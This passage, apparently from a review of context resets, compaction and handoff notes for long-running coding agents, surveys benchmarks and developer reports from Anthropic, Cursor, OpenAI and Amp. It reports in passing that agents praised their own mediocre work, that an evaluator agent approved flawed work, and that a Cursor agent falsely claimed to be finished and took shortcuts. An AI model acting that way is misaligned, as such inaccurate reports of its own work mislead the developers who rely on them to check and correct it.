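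This is useful evidence of what an agent loses when the handoff fails, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the success rate changed, and the number of turns can rise during training for other reasons. In the run that produced their final model, the average rose from about 10 to 21 turns while rewards and benchmark scores improved. The repeated work is stronger evidence than the number of turns, because an agent that didn't know it had finished some work would repeat it.

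The fault was also easy to miss because the run kept producing trajectories and rewards. A harness that resets on a schedule could fail in the same way unless it checks that each handoff note exists and is complete. Yang and colleagues warn that training under these conditions teaches the model to cope with losing information it should have kept. A developer who plans to reset deployed agents might want some of that training, provided the handoff notes work.

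### Tasks in which every clue counts

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on logs in which omitting almost any detail could lead to a wrong answer. Each log records games in which a player tries to guess a hidden item, such as a Pokémon character with a type, abilities and numerical statistics. After each wrong guess, the player learns which attributes match and whether each number is too high or too low. A program generates games until the log is between 32,000 and 4 million tokens long, and the model then answers questions about it. Some questions ask for a detail or a count, and the hardest ask which item fits all the clues.

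Summaries do badly here because losing even one clue can leave the answer undetermined. For example, suppose there are 128 possible items and seven clues, each of which rules out half of the remaining items, so that all seven together identify one item. A summary that keeps each clue independently with 90% probability keeps all seven only 48% of the time, and losing one clue leaves two candidates.

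Fang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, either the whole log or one of four substitutes. The substitutes were ordinary retrieval and three memory systems that extract and organize information for later use. For most log lengths, the model did best with the whole log. One memory system, MemoryOS, was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the logs grew. Retrieval was steadier but stayed well below the full log. The study compares a complete history with a partial one that a program selects, so it doesn't test a reset.

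Some models also scored worse at long context lengths when given the full log. The average scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped sharply beyond 256,000 tokens, and by 1 million tokens they were below 30 and 40 out of 100, respectively. Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at 2 million.

The researchers suggest that much of the difficulty depends on how many tokens a model must go through to collect the evidence for one answer. In logs of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 68.2% of questions correctly when the evidence for each required going through about 540 tokens on average, and 25.3% when it required about 11,400. The questions also differed in kind, so the token count may not explain the whole gap. It is still a sensible measure of how risky discarding context would be, because a summary has more chances to drop something essential when an answer depends on more text.

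The benchmark is harsher than most real work because the log is fixed, so the model can't query the game again about a clue it has lost. It is also harsher because the memory systems had to select what to store without access to the question. An agent playing the game would need only the clues so far, or the list of items that still fit them, and either could be kept in a short note. Software projects resemble the benchmark more when they have many requirements that must all hold at once and aren't written down in one place.

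### One long session or a fresh one for each task

Trimming keeps part of the history word for word, so no model has to rephrase it. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) presents a structured form of trimming for coding agents. The agent marks each stretch of its work as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them, and names the explorations that each action relied on. When the context exceeds 80,000 tokens, the harness deletes the oldest finished actions first, because their results are already in the files. It deletes an exploration completely only after deleting all the actions that relied on it, and it keeps the agent's short description of what it learned. It never deletes the user's messages.

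GPT-5.4 worked through a whole benchmark in a single session with this trimming, while the comparison agent started a fresh session for each task. On the largest benchmark, the single session covered 89 tasks and processed more than 80 million tokens. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Runs | One trimmed session | Fresh session for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
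| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 5 | 68.25 | 68.40 |
| SWE-bench Lite (50 software problems) | 3 | 43.00 | 40.00 |
| Recovery-Bench (tasks another agent failed) | 3 | 66.80 | 69.75 |
| LongCLI-Bench (long programming tasks) | 3 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

Semenov and Dorofeev see no directional signal in these differences, which are within the variation between runs. They present the result as evidence that one session can continue indefinitely without losing accuracy. It can equally be read as evidence that forgetting between unrelated tasks did not measurably reduce accuracy, because the agent that forgot everything after each task did as well as the one that could carry something over.

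That finding is reassuring only for unrelated tasks. No task required anything from the one before it, and the harness had deleted most of the early material long before the session ended. The benchmarks therefore don't measure what an agent would lose by forgetting lessons that later tasks needed, which is the kind of learning Herd has in mind. The researchers also built the tool they were testing, though that conflict of interest is less of a concern for a tie than it would be for a win.

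A case study of three open-source projects compared trimming with ordinary compaction on related tasks. Both agents completed every task on a drawing application and on the database Redis. On the third project, the Linux kernel, they had to add a function that summarizes a running process, then make the result available through the system's file interface. The agent with compaction had lost the details of its first change and had to explore the code again to complete the second. The trimmed agent still had those details, but it later got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator and needed human help. The other agent struggled at the same point. The trimmed agent cost 23% less across the projects, but the comparison covers only one run of each.

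Semenov and Dorofeev found no measurable fall in success when they limited the context to about 50,000 tokens, and inference was up to three times cheaper than with limits above 120,000. However, tasks took up to twice as long because the agent reread parts of the code that the harness had deleted from the context. Raising the limit above 120,000 tokens increased the cost without improving accuracy.

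Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *The Complexity Trap* that hiding old tool results is as efficient as having a model summarize the history. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent that dropped its oldest turns solved almost as many software tasks as one that summarized them. These results are consistent with the larger window's advantage on EdgeBench, because most tasks in these trimming experiments were short enough that one rarely filled 80,000 tokens, and the text the harness removed was either about a different task or still available in the files. On a twelve-hour project, more of the old context concerns the work still to be done, and some of it, such as the record of failed attempts, exists nowhere else unless the agent writes it down.

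## Reports from developers and logs of real use

Companies that build agents run them on longer and messier projects than most benchmarks include. Several have described when they reset the context and why some of them stopped resetting it. These accounts show what goes wrong in practice and what developers tried, but they are weak evidence of how much a reset helps, because a company usually changes several parts of its harness at once, publishes few numbers and has a product to sell.

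### Context anxiety and Anthropic's harness

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) described a way to spread a software project over many context windows. It compared the agents to engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the shift before. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic engineers, explain how the harness works. A first agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also creates a progress file, a code repository and a script that starts the application. Each later session then follows the same steps:

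1. It reads the progress file and checks that the application still runs.
2. It builds one feature that is not yet passing and tests it in a browser.
3. If the test succeeds, it saves the code and marks the feature as passing.
4. If any features remain, the harness starts another session with a fresh context.

Anthropic used the resets because of Claude Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety. It reports that compaction alone did not fix the problem, whereas a fresh agent with a structured handoff note kept working. The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later called the resets "dead weight" for that model.

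In the talk, Prabaker attributed context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and said it disappeared with Opus 4.6, one generation later than in the two written accounts.

Neither written account reports a controlled test of the resets alone. The most striking comparison in Anthropic's account is between a single agent and a full harness, both using Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. The single agent's game ignored the keyboard, while the harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. But Anthropic had already removed the resets from that harness, so the comparison shows the value of its other parts. The resets' extra cost was reason enough to remove them once they stopped helping, so "dead weight" doesn't imply that they made the work worse.

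Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, fixed context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without resetting the context. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts even when it had plenty of room left and consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Reminders at both the start and the end of the prompt helped. So did giving the model a window of 1 million tokens but capping its use at 200,000, after which it behaved normally. The amount of text was still within the usual limit, so the problem came from the model's underestimate of its remaining window, not from context rot. A benefit from resets in a model with context anxiety is therefore poor evidence that resets help models without it.

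Cognition also tried relying on the notes that Sonnet 4.5 wrote for itself. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and performance fell when Cognition used them in place of its own memory system. Anthropic's harness required much more specific records, such as whether each feature had passed its test, which may be why its handoffs worked with the same model.

### A separate evaluator

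Anthropic also had a second agent, with its own context, judge the work, because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The evaluator clicks through the application as a user would and grades it against criteria that it and the builder agreed on before coding started. One stage of the game-making program had 27 criteria.

Even with a clean context, the evaluator was too lenient in early runs. It found real problems, convinced itself they were minor, and approved the work. The engineer had to compare its judgments with his own and rewrite its instructions over several rounds. That fits the finding in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that a reviewer in a new session did not measurably outperform one with the full history.

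With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluation to the end. The builder worked coherently for over two hours on a music program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. Prabaker and Wilson report that agents in these experiments would discard substantial work when their grades stopped improving. These agents ran in one session with compaction, so an agent can sometimes abandon a bad approach without an empty context, at least when it gets repeated outside feedback that the approach is failing.

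Anthropic's newer hosted service keeps a complete log of each session outside the context window, because nobody can reliably predict which tokens an agent will need later. The agent can fetch any part of the log after a compaction. This makes forgetting less harmful but defeats the safety purpose of a reset, since the agent can still retrieve a planted instruction or an old mistake.

### The Ralph Wiggum loop

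The Ralph loop tested on EdgeBench comes from software engineer Geoffrey Huntley, who described it in July 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but persistent character in *The Simpsons*. Geocodio (2026), a software company, presents the whole technique as one line of code that repeatedly runs Claude Code with the same prompt. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* lists a plan, a progress log and an evolving rulebook among the files that carry the work from one pass to the next.

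In *everything is a ralph loop*, Huntley limits each pass of the loop to one task in one repository. He advises developers to watch the loop and fix whatever makes it fail, so a person is still improving the set-up between passes. He claims that developing software now costs less than a fast-food worker's wage, but gives no measurements.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software engineering, the Ralph loop went viral in December 2025, and by May 2026 the major coding harnesses could run a loop from a single prompt. Not all of these loops clear the context. Prabaker and Wilson point out that the Ralph plugin for Claude Code keeps one session, compacts it, and sends the agent back to work when it tries to stop. A developer who reports success with Ralph may therefore have tested persistence without any fresh contexts. On EdgeBench, telling GPT-5.4 to keep pursuing a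 goal in one session raised its score more than the loop with fresh contexts did.

### Fresh starts at Cursor

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reported on projects that ran for weeks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first design in which agents of equal status chose their own tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents did the work of two or three, and they avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which complete them. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. In close to a week, the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Lin concluded that they still needed "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision".

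This is the strongest endorsement of regular resets among the companies' accounts, but the fresh starts were introduced at the same time as the new division of labour. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes what happened when Cursor removed the cycles and had one lead agent run continuously. To keep the agent from drifting, Cursor had it rewrite its notes instead of adding to them, summarize its context at the limit, and question its assumptions. The agent still slept at random, stopped starting workers and claimed to be finished when it wasn't. Lin plausibly blames the number of jobs it had, but the loss of the fresh starts could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two.

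In the final design, planners do no coding, and each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code. The worker then reports its finished work to its planner, along with any concerns, findings and departures from the plan. Most contexts presumably last for only one task, while the project continues for days. The system peaked at about 1,000 saved changes per hour, though this measures only the volume of work. Lin did not intend the browser for outside use and expected its code to have flaws.

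Lin also found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 stayed focused for longer. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that the early stopping had gone away. The shortcuts may have had another cause, but a problem that one company solved by changing models could still occur at another company with a different harness.

*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor compares versions of its harness on real users. Using a more expensive model to summarize the context made a negligible difference to quality, which Cursor judges partly by how much of the agent's code users keep. Cursor gives no figures. Summary quality may matter little, or the test may have been unable to detect its effect. For example, if 10% of sessions contained a summary and the better model improved those by 5 points, the average over all sessions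 would rise by only half a point.

### Compaction at Codex and Amp

In autumn 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints from users that Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written for the Codex team, reports that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. The team changed its compaction method to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning that advised users to start new conversations when possible.

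The finding is plausible, because each summary is another chance to lose a detail. But sessions with more compactions usually have more steps too, and Tibo gives neither figures nor a description of the tests. The finding also supports resets less than the warning suggests, because Codex cleared the context and started again with the summary as the first message, which is mechanically very close to a reset with a handoff note. Repeated resets with poor notes could do the same damage.

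Users report similar problems. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says the agent starts with a clear goal and then gets stuck in cycles of reviews and tests. In *Agents doing weird things since Mon-Tues 9-10th?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a commenter attributes skipped tasks and invented goals to summarization and advises starting a new chat before summarization begins. People whose agents work well rarely post about it, so these reports can show that a failure happens but not how often.

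In November 2025, *Handoff (No More Compaction)* announced that the coding agent Amp had removed compaction because it was lossy and encouraged long, meandering sessions. Users instead stated their next goal, and Amp drafted a prompt for a new session with a list of relevant files. The user could edit the draft before sending it. This is a context reset in which a human checks the note, so any success it had is weak evidence about agents that must write and rely on their own notes.

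Amp (2026) reversed the decision, explaining that the leading models had become "great at handling compaction". The harness now compacts automatically when the window is 90% full. As evidence, Amp reported that its testers complained when compaction was off for a day, but it published no measurements for either change. In July 2026, the developer blog slhck.info (2026) still recommended handoffs over "invisible compaction".

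Anthropic and Amp both dropped their resets within months, and both gave a newer model as the reason. A reset can therefore help one generation of models and be unnecessary for the next, and the same may be true of compaction or a separate evaluator. Developers have to repeat the comparison with each new model. For the same reason, BrowseComp results from older models may not fully apply to newer ones. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 hand subtasks to agents with fresh contexts improved its BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. That is the company's own figure, and some of the gain may have come from the subagents doing more searching. None of these companies' accounts covers GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 still benefit from resets.

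### How often real sessions compact

Logs of ordinary use show how often agents reach the point where a harness has to shorten the context. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected logs of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers, including themselves, between September 2025 and June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were among the models. The University of Washington project has since grown to 8,058 sessions. TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* counts a compaction when three things happen:

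- The context shrinks by at least 64,000 tokens in one step.
- Before the drop, it was at least 75% as long as the longest context in that session.
- It does not return to 75% of its earlier length within the next three steps.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,319 | 2,739 |
| Sessions with at least one compaction | 235 (4.4%) | 477 (17.4%) |
| Average number of compactions in those sessions | 2.28 | 4.16 |
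| Compactions that interrupted the agent's own work | 67.0% | 82.5% |

The TraceLab paper, which found nearly the same percentages in an earlier, smaller set, says the difference is consistent with Codex's shorter context. The difference isn't evidence that either agent works better, because the logs don't record whether tasks succeeded, and the public version omits conversation text to protect privacy. Most of the developers were researchers building computer systems, who may use agents more heavily than other programmers.

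Counting compactions misses the most common kind of forgetting, which happens when a developer closes one session and opens another. The median session in the paper's data contained a single request, so at least half of sessions ended before the agent needed to remember anything from one request to the next. The following session started with an empty context, apart from project files and any saved instructions. Developers evidently get useful work out of agents this way. They also choose when to start again and can give the new session whatever information it needs.

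A schedule that cleared the context during a task would be much more disruptive. The average session had about 74 steps that followed a tool result, while the median had only 15, so long sessions account for a large share of the work. A model call typically had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context to read. Clearing the context at 100,000 tokens would therefore affect sessions that contain more than half of all model calls, a far larger share than the share of sessions in which the context was compacted. It would also save money, because rereading earlier context made up 59.5% of the estimated cost in these logs, even at the discounted price for cached tokens.
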